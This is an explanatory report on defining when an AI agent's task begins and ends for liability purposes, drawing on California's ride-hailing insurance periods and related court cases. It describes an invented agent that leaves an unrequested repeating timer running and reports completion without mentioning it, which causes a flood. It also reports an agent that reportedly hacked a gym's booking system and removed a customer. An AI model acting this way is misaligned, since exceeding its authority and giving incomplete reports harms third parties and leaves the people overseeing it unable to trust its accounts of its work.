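# Defining when an AI agent's task begins and ends for responsibility purposes

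## What a task boundary is and why responsibility depends on it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and carries them out with tools. It can send messages, change files, run programs or make payments, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text for a person to act on. A task is a piece of work that someone gives to an agent. One event starts the task and another ends it, and the task boundary is the rule that determines which events those are.

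A rule for when a task begins and ends matters when an agent does damage, because who pays can depend on whether the damaging act was part of a task. A supplier may have promised to cover only what its agent does during a task, and an insurer may have priced and covered only the time the agent spends working. Ride-hailing companies have fought over this kind of boundary since 2013, when a driver waiting for a fare killed a child in San Francisco.

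### How one run unfolds

Most current agents combine a large language model, which generates text and chooses the next step, with ordinary software that carries out the step. *How the agent loop works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives an example. A developer types an instruction to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request for the software to run a command. The software runs the tests and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model requests the contents of two files, reads them, and then requests an edit and a second test run. All three tests pass. The model then reports the fix in a sentence, and the loop ends because this response contains no tool call.

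A run is one pass through that loop, from instruction to result. The model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so no one, including the developer, knows all the steps in advance.

A run can also stop early if it reaches a developer's limit on steps or spending, if an error interrupts the loop, or if the user cancels it. Anthropic's kit sets neither limit by default. A run that ends normally may still leave something undone. OpenAI warns developers to inspect the output of completed work because completion does not guarantee that every tool succeeded.

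### Why a task has no natural edges

In the example, the run, the session, the developer's goal and the agent's credentials begin and end at different times. The developer would probably say that the task began with the instruction and ended when the tests passed, which is reasonable but describes only the run.

A session is the stored conversation together with the agent's settings and saved work, and it outlasts the run. In OpenAI's system, a message sent to an idle session starts a new cycle of work, while a message sent during a cycle steers the work already under way. Anthropic's users can resume an old session with its context restored, or fork it into a second version and leave the original unchanged. One session may therefore hold twenty runs with days between them. Some runs may begin without anyone typing a message, since OpenAI also lets developers schedule work for a later time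 or on a repeating schedule.

The user's goal has even less definite boundaries. Someone who asks for three tests to pass may ultimately want a login page that works by Friday. Reaching that goal could take five runs across three sessions, or it could never happen, and no software event marks when the user stops wanting it.

Credentials are the keys and tokens that let an agent into other systems. NIST, the US standards agency, points out in its blog post *Back to the Future* that short-lived agents are common, but that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the quickest way to get it working. An agent can therefore finish a ten-minute job and keep its access for months. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks industry a related question, whether the data that identify an agent should last for one task or stay fixed.

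Inconsistent vocabulary makes this worse. Anthropic uses "turn" for a single round trip inside the loop, so the auth.ts example has four turns. OpenAI uses it for the whole cycle of work, and its *Running agents* equates one run with one turn of the application. A contract that covered acts "during a turn" could cover a few seconds with one supplier and an afternoon with the other. A run can also include idle time. OpenAI tells developers to treat a wait for human approval as a pause in the same run, so a run could stay open all weekend if nobody answers.

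Engineers can define a task boundary where none exists, as in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in 2025 so that one agent can hand work to another. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation describes the task as the protocol's "core unit of action", with its own identifier and a separate one for the wider context that groups several tasks. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists nine states for a task, of which four are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. After a final state the task accepts no further messages, and a new message starts a new task. This boundary is clear but limited, because an agent may answer a simple request without creating a task, and the protocol does not expose what the agent does internally. "Completed" is the agent's own report and does not prove that everything the agent set in motion has stopped.

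### The parties, and an invented case

Suppose a hotel with a rooftop pool shares its building with private flats and uses an AI agent to operate the building's equipment. On Thursday at 21:00 the night manager tells the agent to refill the pool that night. The agent sets a timer that opens the water valve at 21:00 and shuts it at 23:00, and at 23:05 it reports that the pool is full. But it has set the timer to repeat daily. On Friday at 21:00 the valve opens again, the pool overflows, and by midnight water is running into the flat below. The flat's owner is away until Monday, when she finds the damage, and repairs cost £12,000.

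Five parties matter here:

- The model developer trained the language model inside the agent.
- The provider built the agent and supplied it to the hotel. It may be the same company as the model developer, or a different one.
- The deployer is the hotel, which put the agent to work for its own purposes.
- The user is the night manager, who gave the instruction.
- The third party is the flat's owner, who has no contract with any of them.

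Real supply chains involve more parties. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from a working group convened by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, also includes the firms that supply tools and the platforms on which others build agents. One company can fill several of these roles.

### How responsibility attaches

If there is a contract, it applies first. The hotel and the provider can agree in advance who pays for what, and they can tie those obligations to specific tasks. But ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the flat's owner gets nothing directly from their agreement.

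Someone in her position would usually sue in negligence, which Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* describes as often decisive where no contract covers the loss. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. The type of harm must have been foreseeable, but IMDA's group noted that exactly how it happened generally need not have been.

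Under strict product liability, a claimant must show that a product was defective but does not have to prove carelessness. A new EU directive extends this liability to AI systems that enter the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. The position in the United States is less certain. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

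Vicarious liability is liability for what someone else does on your behalf. An employer is liable for what an employee does within the bounds of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong, but usually not for what an independent contractor does. Whether the doctrine applies to software is unsettled. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, think it may suit increasingly autonomous agents, while the Singapore group agreed that AI agents are not legal persons and gave priority to contract and tort.

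Insurance shifts a loss, within the policy's limits, to a company that was paid a premium to cover it. Interface's think-tank brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) recommends borrowing the UK arrangement for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from the firm that was best able to prevent the harm.

This needs little, if any, new law. Most of the Singapore group thought that the common law could handle many cases. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert body on English law and technology, reached a similar view in July 2026, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Establishing what the agent did, when and for whom will probably be harder.

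### Act, harm and discovery

The question "When did it happen?" has at least three answers in the hotel case. The act was opening the valve on Friday at 21:00. The harm began around midnight, when water reached the flat, and was discovered on Monday. The gaps can be much longer than a weekend. In the Singapore group's hypothetical case, identity theft follows a data leak, and Interface notes that some harms become observable only over time or at scale.

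A task boundary has to specify whether it applies to when the agent acts or when the loss arises. A promise that covers acts during a task can include harm that appears after the task ends, but one that covers only losses arising during the task excludes nearly everything that goes wrong after the agent has reported back.

The parties can dispute even which act is at issue. The provider will point to Friday, when no run was in progress, and the hotel to Thursday, when the agent created the repeating timer during the job. That timer is a side effect, a change the agent caused that was not part of the result the manager wanted.

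### Time and scope

When an agent acted is a separate question from whether it had permission to act. Lawyers call the limits of that permission the scope of authority. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. It reportedly broke into the gym's booking software and removed another customer. The problem was the agent's method. On any sensible reading, the act fell within the task, because the user had asked for a place and the agent had not yet secured one.

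Friday's flood is nearly the reverse. Filling the pool is the sort of thing the hotel wanted the agent to do, and moving the same valve in the same way was fine on Thursday, so the problem was the day. The flood could still have happened under a general permission to operate the valve, and a rule about timing would not have caught the hacking.

An agent's working credentials don't settle whether it was still on its task or had permission to act. An API key (a code that lets a program use an online service) works for anyone who holds it and typically gives broad access, as NIST explains, so a successful login is weak evidence of what the deployer meant to allow or for how long.

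### What the boundary does to the loss

A task boundary affects how a loss is divided among the parties. Suppose the provider has promised to reimburse the hotel for damage from "acts of the agent in the course of a task". If a task ends when the agent reports its result, this one ended at 23:05 on Thursday. The flood falls outside it, and the hotel bears whatever the flat's owner recovers. If a task ends only when everything the agent started has stopped, this one was still open on Friday, and the provider must reimburse the hotel. The parties' conduct is the same in both cases, so the definition alone determines who bears the £12,000 loss.

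A boundary can also leave nobody else responsible for the loss, so the victim bears it. Suppose the hotel's insurance covers "tasks that staff give the agent" and its insurer also treats the report as the end of the task. Then neither the provider's promise nor the policy covers Friday night. The hotel must pay from its own funds if the flat's owner can prove negligence, but it can reasonably answer that the manager checked the pool on Thursday, found the water at the right level, and had a report that mentioned no timer. The flat's owner has no contract with the provider. She may not have a negligence claim against it either, since the Singapore group was unsure whether a provider's relationship with strangers is close enough to create a duty of care. If both claims fail, she pays for her own repairs. She might still have a product liability claim, which depends on whether the agent was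 defective rather than on whether it was in the middle of a task, but only in a country whose law extends that liability to software.

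## How ride-hailing divided a driver's time into insured periods

Under California's 2013 ride-hailing rules, a driver's own policy and the company's policy could both leave out the time the driver spent waiting for a fare. The provider's promise and the insurance policy in the hotel case had the same defect. In 2014 California narrowed its coverage gap by writing start and end events into law.

A ride-hailing driver uses a private car, and insurers and regulators now divide the driver's time into four numbered periods. In Period 0 the app is off. In Period 1 the app is on and the driver is waiting for a request. Period 2 runs from accepting a request to the pickup, and Period 3 covers the time the passenger is in the car. The 2013 rules did not use these labels.

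### The 2013 rule

The California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger carriers other than taxis. In September 2013, its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* created a category for businesses such as Lyft and UberX, the transportation network company (TNC). Each TNC had to carry at least $1 million per incident in liability insurance, which pays people whom a driver injures. This requirement applied to drivers "while they are providing TNC services". The commissioners did not define "providing TNC services", although they carefully defined a TNC.

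Lyft thought the phrase was clear enough, according to *Reply Comments of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2014), a filing by the city's transport agency (SFMTA) and its airport. But a white paper by the state's insurance department, which SFMTA also filed, found that people interpreted it differently. The CPUC cited a nearby clause on prearranged rides and said coverage began when the driver accepted a request. Some companies had said it began later, when the passenger got in. Under either reading, the $1 million did not cover a driver who was waiting for a request. Marzia Zafar, the commission's policy director, later conceded to Carrier Management (2014), an insurance trade publication, that there had been "some ambiguity".

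The commission had been warned that drivers' own policies would not fill the gap. In January 2013, a trade group for six of the largest car insurers reported that personal policies normally exclude claims from carrying passengers for a charge. The commission replied that its required insurance would apply even where a driver's own policy did not. That reply dealt with crashes during a trip but not with crashes outside one, because the insurance requirement contained the undefined phrase.

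### The Liu collision and the coverage gap

On 31 December 2013, an Uber driver with the app on and no passenger hit a mother and her two children in a San Francisco crosswalk. Six-year-old Sofia Liu died, and her mother and brother were seriously injured. By mid-March, the mother's medical treatment had reportedly cost almost $500,000. The family sued Uber, which denied coverage. The driver's personal insurer had not denied coverage by April, but SFMTA pointed out that the driver's policy might pay little. California then required private drivers to carry only $15,000 in coverage for injury to one person, $30,000 for injury to several and $5,000 for property damage.

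So a waiting driver might have had no insurance coverage, or too little.

Whether a driver's personal policy applied in Period 1, when the driver was waiting for a request with the app open, depended on small differences in wording. Personal policies contain a livery exclusion, which removes cover when the driver uses the car commercially, but California's nearly 100 car insurers did not use a standard text. The insurance department's white paper, in the SFMTA filing, compared samples. One insurer excluded any car that the driver was using "while available for hire by the public", which could remove cover in Period 1 as well as during a trip. Another excluded a car only "while used to carry persons or property for a charge", so a driver alone in the car might still have cover. Two drivers waiting with the same app open could therefore differ in whether they were insured.

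It is hard to say how often neither policy would have paid. The department called the possibility small in its white paper, but within a week the Insurance Commissioner, Dave Jones, told the CPUC without qualification that existing personal insurance "does not cover TNC related driving". The department's weaker claim fits the evidence better. The department had heard of insurers paying some claims from drivers with passengers and denying others, and an insurer facing a $30,000 limit might rather pay that than litigate the exclusion. But an injured person still had to find out which insurer would pay, possibly by suing.

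### Three periods

In a letter of 7 April 2014, which SFMTA attached to its comments, Jones proposed that "providing TNC services" cover three periods: while the app is open with no match, from accepting a match until pickup, and from pickup until the passenger is safely out of the car. In each period, the company would need $1 million of primary insurance, which pays first, without waiting for another policy. Jones's department had asked for primary insurance before the 2013 decision, but the CPUC had settled for a company policy that would pay whatever the driver's policy did not. The department worried that an injured person might then have to pursue two insurers, which is especially hard without a lawyer.

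The companies had already begun to extend their cover voluntarily. In February 2014 Uber and Lyft bought collision insurance and uninsured-motorist insurance, which pays when the driver at fault has no policy. Uber then announced liability cover for Period 1 of $50,000 per person, $100,000 per incident and $25,000 for property damage. The department welcomed this but noted that no rule required Uber to keep the cover or its competitors to match it. According to the Senate Insurance Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2014), Uber and Lyft also assumed that drivers' personal policies were always primary and that their own cover would pay only after a personal insurer had refused the claim.

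None of the companies wanted to be required to provide $1 million in cover during Period 1. They said that a logged-on driver might be running an errand or have three companies' apps open at once, and that a driver with a cheap policy could crash and then switch the app on to get better cover. Lyft complained that it would have to give drivers free insurance. Jones replied that the company benefits whenever a driver shows as available, even during an errand, and that the companies control their apps and are best placed to stop abuse. The second point is strong, since an injured pedestrian cannot stop a driver from logging on after a crash. But it does not show that a driver having coffee with the app open poses enough risk to justify $1 million in cover.

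On 10 June the CPUC's president, Michael Peevey, proposed adopting the three periods with $1 million of insurance in each (CPUC, 2014), but the Legislature acted before the CPUC did.

### Bargaining over Period 1

Assemblymember Susan Bonilla had introduced a bill, AB 2293, in February. Two insurers' associations sponsored it to keep ride-hailing losses out of personal policies. By June, hardly anyone still disputed the $1 million for Periods 2 and 3. The dispute was over Period 1, for which the proposed figure changed five times in eleven weeks. The table applies each proposal to a $600,000 injury to one person.

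| Date in 2014 | Liability cover proposed for Period 1 | Pays | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | CPUC proposal: $1 million | $600,000 | $0 |
| 19 June | AB 2293: $50,000 per person, $100,000 per incident | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| 2 July | AB 2293: $750,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| 20 August | AB 2293: $100,000 per person, $300,000 per incident, plus excess cover of $1 million in total | $600,000 | $0 |
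| 22 August | AB 2293: $50,000 per person, $100,000 per incident, plus $500,000 excess | $550,000 | $50,000 |
| 26 August | AB 2293: the same, but $200,000 excess | $250,000 | $350,000 |

Excess cover is a second layer that starts paying where the first runs out.

Jones, Peevey and the city of San Francisco argued for $1 million in coverage. That amount matched what San Francisco required of taxis, and two witnesses had told Jones's department that Period 1 was the most dangerous part of the job because surge pricing, which temporarily raises fares, encouraged drivers to rush across town. Nobody had loss data to test this claim. The Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2014) described any figure for such a new business as "a bit of a guess".

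Uber and Lyft proposed limits of $50,000 per person and $100,000 per incident, with $30,000 for property, which Colorado had just adopted. They said that there is no passenger in the car during Period 1, and that a $1 million requirement would destroy their business model and deter insurers. They feared that higher minimums for Period 1 could raise their total insurance rates by 30 to 40 percent. They also pointed out that their figures were more than three times the personal minimum. But the Senate Insurance Committee's staff noted that the state had set the personal minimum in 1974 to keep premiums low rather than to reflect damage. In 2014 dollars, that minimum was about $72,000 per person and $145,000 per incident, more than the companies were offering.

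The same staff suggested $750,000, the amount the CPUC already required of charter carriers with up to seven seats. They cited the Liu collision and observed that a mandatory minimum often sets the framework for a settlement because few drivers have assets worth pursuing. The July text of the California Legislature's *AB 2293* (2014) then went further, with a clause making the company assume all of the driver's liability above the limit in Period 1, but the final version omitted it.

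The consumer group United Policyholders supported the August compromise of $100,000 and $300,000. In its letter, *Amended AB2293 Support*, the group said it wanted victims compensated "without coverage battles and undue litigation" and valued the excess layer for catastrophic injuries. Los Angeles used the same two limits in its own rules. Uber and Lyft were still listed as opponents in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Bill Analysis* (2014) of 25 August, after the excess layer had fallen to $500,000. Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft, Legislature Give Nod to California Rideshare Bill* (2014) reported that they changed sides once the layer fell to $200,000. Both houses passed the bill, and the governor signed it on 17 September.

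In the last four days of bargaining, the uncovered part of a $600,000 injury rose from $50,000 to $350,000. The insurers had kept ride-hailing claims out of personal policies, and the companies had Period 1 coverage they could afford. No one had established that $250,000 was the right amount of coverage for the time a driver spent waiting. The Legislature ordered a study, due by the end of 2017, of whether the limits fitted the risk.

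### Sections 5433 and 5434

The law took effect on 1 July 2015. Its main provisions are sections 5433 and 5434 of the Public Utilities Code, which summaries often get wrong. Law firms' guides number the periods in different ways, but the statute does not number them. The July draft defined Periods One, Two and Three, while the final text describes only two periods, one with higher insurance limits than the other.

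Under section 5433(b), in FindLaw's copy of the code, the higher limit of $1 million in primary cover for death, injury and property damage applies once the driver accepts a ride request. This cover ends when the driver completes the transaction in the app or when the ride is complete, "whichever is later". The limit is the same in Periods 2 and 3, so it doesn't depend on whether the car had picked up its passenger before hitting a pedestrian.

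The words "whichever is later" are the first of the statute's two later-of rules. Suppose a driver taps the button that closes the fare at 18:00, hits a cyclist at 18:02 and drops off the passenger at 18:04. If the tap alone ended the period, the cover would have fallen to the lower limits two minutes before the crash. Now suppose the passenger gets out at 18:00 and the driver closes the fare at 18:04. If the end of the ride alone ended the period, the cover would again have fallen before the crash. Under the later-of rule, the $1 million applies in both cases, so the driver can't end the period early by tapping, nor can the insurer by disputing when the ride ended. Acceptance alone starts the period, with no matching later-of rule.

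The lower limits in section 5433(c) apply from log-on until the driver accepts a request, and again from the end of each ride until the driver accepts another or logs off. The minimums are $50,000 per person and $100,000 per incident for death or injury, and $30,000 for property damage. The company must also hold at least $200,000 of excess cover per occurrence, for itself and the driver. In 2016 an Uber subsidiary asked the CPUC to confirm that this excess cover is required only while the driver is waiting for a request, and *Resolution TL-19122* (2016) adopted the correction.

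The driver, the company or both may buy the required insurance. If the company relies on a driver's policy, it must verify that the driver maintains it and that the insurer wrote it specifically for ride-hailing. If that policy lapses, for example because the driver forgot to pay a premium, section 5433(e) requires the company to provide the required cover "beginning with the first dollar of a claim".

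California's section 5433 requires primary cover in both stretches of time, and subsection (d) provides that this cover shall not depend on a personal insurer first denying the claim. Many guides still describe the Period 1 cover as contingent, meaning that it pays only after the driver's personal insurer has refused. Uber and Lyft's voluntary cover did work like that before the law. The confusion may also come from a clause that lets the company's Period 1 policy apply where the driver has no ride-hailing policy, which is separate from the driver's ordinary car insurance.

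A liability insurer usually has to pay for the insured person's lawyers as well as for any damages. In Period 1, only the insurer that provides the ride-hailing cover has a duty to defend the driver. Personal insurers had wanted this because they could otherwise spend money defending a driver just to prove that their policy did not apply.

Under section 5433(f), the insurance minimums do not limit the company's liability. Someone whose losses exceed the minimums may sue the company for the rest, but must still prove that the company is liable, because the section does not create a new claim.

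*Public Utilities Code section 5434*, as published on Public.Law, says that a driver's personal policy provides no cover and no defence from the moment the driver logs on until the driver logs off or the passenger leaves the car, again "whichever is later". An insurer can choose to sell cover for that time, but only expressly. Because the period ends at the later event, a driver cannot restore cover under the personal policy by logging off in the middle of a ride.

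The two rules use slightly different end events, so coverage can be unclear at the end of a ride. Suppose a driver reaches the destination, closes the fare and logs off, then hits a cyclist while moving the car out of a bus lane, with the passenger still inside collecting her bags. Under section 5434, the driver's personal policy does not apply, because the passenger is still in the car. Whether section 5433 still requires the company's $1 million in coverage depends on whether the ride was already "complete", a word the statute does not define. Under the CPUC's summary, the $1 million applies until the passenger exits, so it would cover the accident. If the ride was instead complete when the driver closed the fare, no policy has to pay for an accident in the short time before the passenger gets out.

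The opposite mismatch does less harm. If the passenger has left and the driver has logged off but the fare is still open, the company's cover continues while the statutory bar on the personal policy has ended. The two insurers may then argue over who pays, but the cyclist can claim from at least one of them. For an AI agent, a provider's promise and a deployer's insurance policy could be mismatched in the same way if each used a different event to mark the end of the task.

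### Time that the app does not record

California set the boundaries between periods at events that an app can record to the second. The Senate Insurance Committee's staff called the result "a bright line, but not necessarily an accurate one". Drivers heading for a busy district sometimes switch the app off to avoid requests on the way. They are driving for work, but under the statute they are in Period 0. United Policyholders supported the bill but warned about this problem. Taxi groups wanted commercial insurance around the clock, as taxis have, which would have removed the boundary but cost much more for someone who drives five hours a week.

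Jones warned that a driver who carries a regular client outside the app probably has no insurance for that trip. The company's policy applies only when the driver is using the app, and the driver's personal policy excludes carrying passengers for money.

San Francisco's airport dealt with one such case by requiring insurance for a period defined by place as well as time. SFMTA's comments called it a fourth period, and it ran from the drop-off until the driver left airport roads. The reasoning was that a driver leaving the terminal after dropping off a paying passenger is not on a personal errand. Section 5433's waiting period covers most of these drivers, but it doesn't cover those who log off at the kerb.

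As passed, AB 2293 also had no rule for drivers with several apps open, a question Lyft had raised. The committee's staff had said that if three companies each had to insure the same minute, an injured person might claim the full limit from each, or the three might share a single limit.

### One $600,000 claim in four periods

Suppose a driver carelessly injures one pedestrian, whose losses total $600,000, and everyone has bought only the insurance the law requires. The "early 2014" column shows the position before Uber voluntarily extended its coverage. The "now" column uses California's personal minimum, which the state raised to $30,000 for one person in 2025.

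| Period | Required cover pays, early 2014 | Required cover pays, now | Left without required cover, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: app off | $15,000 | $30,000 | $570,000 |
| 1: waiting | $0 to $15,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| 2: driving to the pickup | $600,000, if services began at acceptance | $600,000 | $0 |
| 3: passenger in the car | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 |

In Period 1 today, the first layer pays its $50,000 limit for one person and the excess layer adds $200,000. The pedestrian can pursue the driver personally for the remaining $350,000, or try to hold the company liable. If the driver had accepted a ride one second before the collision, insurance would have covered the full $600,000, even though the driving, the injury and the risk to people on the street would have been the same.

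Before AB 2293, the amount the pedestrian could recover in Period 1 depended on the livery exclusion in the driver's personal policy. The pedestrian might get nothing if the exclusion was worded broadly, and $15,000 if it was worded narrowly. Period 2 was also uncertain, because a company that said its services began at the pickup could argue that its $1 million in coverage did not apply yet. AB 2293 ended that argument and raised the minimum coverage in Period 1 from possibly nothing to $250,000.

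This coverage would not have been enough for the Liu family. The first layer pays at most $100,000 in total when several people are injured, so the two layers together would have paid at most $300,000 for the three victims. The mother's treatment alone had reportedly cost nearly $500,000 within eleven weeks.

### Other states and SB 371

Colorado enacted the first law, on 5 June 2014, requiring $50,000, $100,000 and $30,000 of primary cover in Period 1. In March 2015 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a white paper for legislators that used the same three periods. That month Uber, Lyft and a group of large insurers agreed on a model bill. It required $50,000, $100,000 and $25,000 of cover while the driver waited for a request, and $1 million from acceptance to the end of the ride. Most states later passed similar laws. The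 model bill has no equivalent of California's $200,000 excess layer. Where a state adopted it unchanged, the required insurance covers $50,000 of the loss to the pedestrian hit in Period 1 and leaves the other $550,000 uncovered.

The states largely took the $50,000 figure from a settlement between the two industries that would have to pay, rather than each studying the risk of waiting. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the figure than it looks. The division into periods has better support, since regulators, insurers and the companies all found they needed it to determine whose policy applied.

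California's most recent change, SB 371, did not alter the periods or the Period 1 minimums. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. On 1 January 2026, it reduced the uninsured and underinsured motorist cover that companies must provide while a passenger is in the car from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per incident. This cover applies when someone else causes the crash and has little or no insurance. A passenger with $600,000 of injuries from an uninsured driver could previously have recovered all of it from the required cover, and can now recover $60,000. The required cover for injuries that the ride-hailing driver causes is still $1 million, so the amount required for a passenger in Period 3 now depends heavily on which driver was at fault.

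## What the lawsuits over ride-hailing boundaries decided

Courts decide whether Uber or Lyft is itself liable for a driver's mistakes, because the insurance minimums do not settle that question. California's courts have refused to hold the companies liable for drivers who were off the app. The first of these lawsuits involved a driver who was waiting for a fare, and it ended without a ruling on whether the company was liable.

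### Liu v. Uber

Sofia Liu's family sued Uber on 24 January 2014, according to *Precedent-Setting Sophia Liu Uber Wrongful Death Injury Lawsuit*, a page by the family's lawyers, Dolan Law Firm. The main theory was vicarious liability. Mangalindan (2014), in *Driver liability issues raise questions for car-sharing startups*, reported that the family argued Uber was responsible because the driver, Syed Muzzafar, had the app open and was looking for passengers. Insurance Journal (2015) noted that the family's lawyers also said using the app may have contributed to the crash. The suit included product liability claims as well.

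Only the first theory depends on whether waiting is part of Uber's business. A phone that requires a driver's attention could be dangerous whether or not the driver counts as working, so the product claims might have succeeded even if Uber had won the argument about waiting.

*Proposition 22 and Transportation Network Carriers* (Dolan, 2021), written by the family's lawyer, reports that Uber said it was only an application and that the driver alone was liable. Uber also said that the driver, Muzzafar, was not providing services because he was still looking for a passenger. Its $1 million policy applied from the moment a passenger hailed a car until the drop-off. The start of coverage shows what the insurer agreed to pay for, but it is weak evidence about whom the driver was working for a minute earlier.

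Dolan has since pointed to a California statute that might have helped the family. Under section 5354 of the Public Utilities Code, the conduct of a "person offering to afford the authorized service" with a permit holder's approval counts as the permit holder's own. A driver waiting with the app open fits "offering" fairly well. But the section applies to "construing and enforcing" its own chapter, which regulates carriers, so a court could decline to use it in a negligence claim.

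The family and Uber settled in July 2015, so no court had to choose between their positions. The family asked the court to keep the terms sealed to protect Sofia's brother, as Fortune (2015) reported.

The collision then led to a second lawsuit, between Uber and the insurer Evanston. Uber had bought three layers of cover. The first insurer, National Union, accepted the claim under a business auto policy with a $1 million limit. Evanston, whose policy added up to $5 million above that, refused, citing one clause that limited cover to operations at twelve office addresses and another that excluded cars used away from those offices. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Evanston Insurance Company v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* in December 2015 that this reading would confine the auto cover to crashes in Uber's office hallways. He called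 that result absurd and let Uber's bad-faith claim proceed.

The insurers' dispute therefore depended on a location clause, not on Muzzafar's status in the app. The two sides reached a deal in principle in June 2016, according to Law360's *Evanston Insurance Company v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, and later agreed to dismiss the case. Neither lawsuit over Sofia's death produced a ruling on whether a waiting driver was at work.

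### The drive home and the going-and-coming rule

Long before ride-hailing, courts had adopted the going-and-coming rule, under which an employer is normally not liable for an employee's driving to or from work. WorkCompWriter's *Going and Coming Rule Bars Tort Action Filed Against CA Employer* (2022) explains the theory that employment is suspended from the time the employee leaves work. LFLM's *Hernandez and the Ever Growing Going and Coming Rule* (2025) traces California's rule to a 1916 workers' compensation case and notes that it is often defined more by its exceptions than by the rule itself.

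One exception may apply when an employer requires an employee to make a car available for work. A plaintiff invoked it against iDrip Vape, a shop whose employee, Mr Rihani, often drove his own car to the bank or to suppliers. The court declined to apply it, according to Horvitz & Levy, the shop's lawyers. Rihani had made no work trip that day, and the shop did not require him to keep the car ready for emergency supply runs.

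Another exception concerns risks that work creates and the employee carries onto the road, such as exhaustion. In the case WorkCompWriter describes, an employee named Villegas crashed on the way home. She had worked a normal eight-hour shift after sixteen hours off, and the court found no evidence that the job had made her dangerously tired. If there had been such evidence, the employer might have been liable for the crash even though it happened after work.

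This rule is awkward to apply to ride-hailing because the driver has no fixed workplace. Suppose two drivers live in the same street and both drive to the airport to find passengers. The one who logs on at home is in Period 1 for the whole journey, while the one who logs on at the terminal looks like a commuter.

*Marez v. Lyft* (2020) concerned whether Lyft's interest in a rented car made it liable for a crash that happened while the driver was logged out of the app. Jonathan Gaurano had rented the car through Lyft's Express Drive programme. He could use it for personal trips, but he had to give a minimum number of Lyft rides each week and could not drive it for a competitor. According to Lyft's programme materials, Lyft's insurance was primary while he was logged in, and the rental company Hertz's insurance applied when he wasn't. He hit the plaintiffs while driving home from a gaming conference,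 where he had been working for someone else. He was not logged in and didn't intend to drive for Lyft that day.

The injured people argued that Gaurano was effectively acting for Lyft whenever he drove the rental, according to Midpage's *Marez v. Lyft, Inc* (2020). They said Lyft controlled how he used the car and encouraged personal driving in it, and that he needed to be in it to pick up passengers. The Court of Appeal upheld summary judgment for Lyft, a decision made without a trial because no disputed fact could change the result. It found that the trip was purely personal and Lyft gained nothing from it. The possibility that he would log on was not enough by itself to turn all his personal driving into work, according to Justia's summary of *Marez v. Lyft, Inc*.

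That result seems right on the facts, since the opposite one would have made Lyft liable at all hours for anyone who rented one of these cars. But the case was easy for Lyft because Gaurano had spent the day at another job. The court didn't have to consider someone who had just finished driving for Lyft or was about to start.

### Four minutes off the app

The California Court of Appeal decided a harder case in *Kim v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2024). Ralph Wilson drove for Uber for almost five hours on the night of 18 January 2020. According to Uber's records, he went offline at 2:24 a.m. in West Los Angeles. At 2:28, more than a mile away, he called 911 to report that he had hit a pedestrian, Mackenzie Kim.

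Kim argued that Wilson could have been driving to a busy area, intending to log on when he arrived. An offline driver can leave the app open, still see which areas have surge prices, and go back online within 30 seconds. Kim also attacked Wilson's credibility. Wilson said he had driven for about two hours, less than half the time Uber recorded. He also said he had been to McDonald's before the crash, which Kim argued he could not have fitted into four minutes.

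The court upheld summary judgment for Uber. Kim's account had "too many 'could haves'", and nothing showed that Wilson had driven towards a surge area while offline. During those five hours he had gone offline only once before, for a few seconds, but this time he stayed offline until 11 February. The doubt about his trip to McDonald's didn't matter, because nobody disputed when he had gone offline.

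The court gave two reasons that would lead to different results in a case with better evidence. First, Kim had no proof of where Wilson was heading or why. Second, any plan to drive later was "irrelevant to his status" because he was offline and could not accept a ride. Suppose a driver texts a friend, "Going offline until I get to the airport, then back to work", and hits someone on the way. A jury might hear the case under the first reason, but Uber would win without a trial under the second. The second outcome looks more likely because the court put more weight on app status, but the court did not have such a message to consider.

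In Kim, an Uber representative testified that he couldn't tell from the data whether Wilson or the app had changed the status to offline. The court answered that no evidence suggested the app had acted on its own. That answer is good where a driver normally taps the button, but it would be much weaker for an AI agent that marks its own tasks as finished.

### A former driver who kept the decals

The attacker in *Doe v. Uber Techs, Inc* (2024) no longer worked for Uber. According to the Ninth Circuit's order setting out the facts, a woman whose phone battery was running low in August 2018 asked her boyfriend to order her an Uber. Her phone died before she received the details of the car, so she got into one with an Uber decal that stopped in front of her. The driver, Brandon Sherman, kidnapped and sexually assaulted her. Uber had already dismissed him for sexually assaulting two passengers,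 but he had kept the decals.

The Ninth Circuit ruled differently on the woman's two kinds of claim in *Jane Doe v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2025), which amended an August 2024 decision. Her vicarious liability claims relied on ostensible agency, the idea that Uber had made Sherman look like its driver. The court dismissed these claims because, even if he had appeared to work for Uber, the assault would have been outside the scope of that apparent job. It did not base this ruling on the date of his dismissal.

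Her negligence claim concerned Uber's own conduct, and two of the three judges allowed it to continue. They held that Uber owed her a duty of reasonable care because it had put strangers together in cars and marketed itself to vulnerable people as safe. Uber also knew that impostors were attacking passengers, but had not required dismissed drivers to return their decals. The judges left a jury to decide whether Uber had been careless and whether it had caused the assault.

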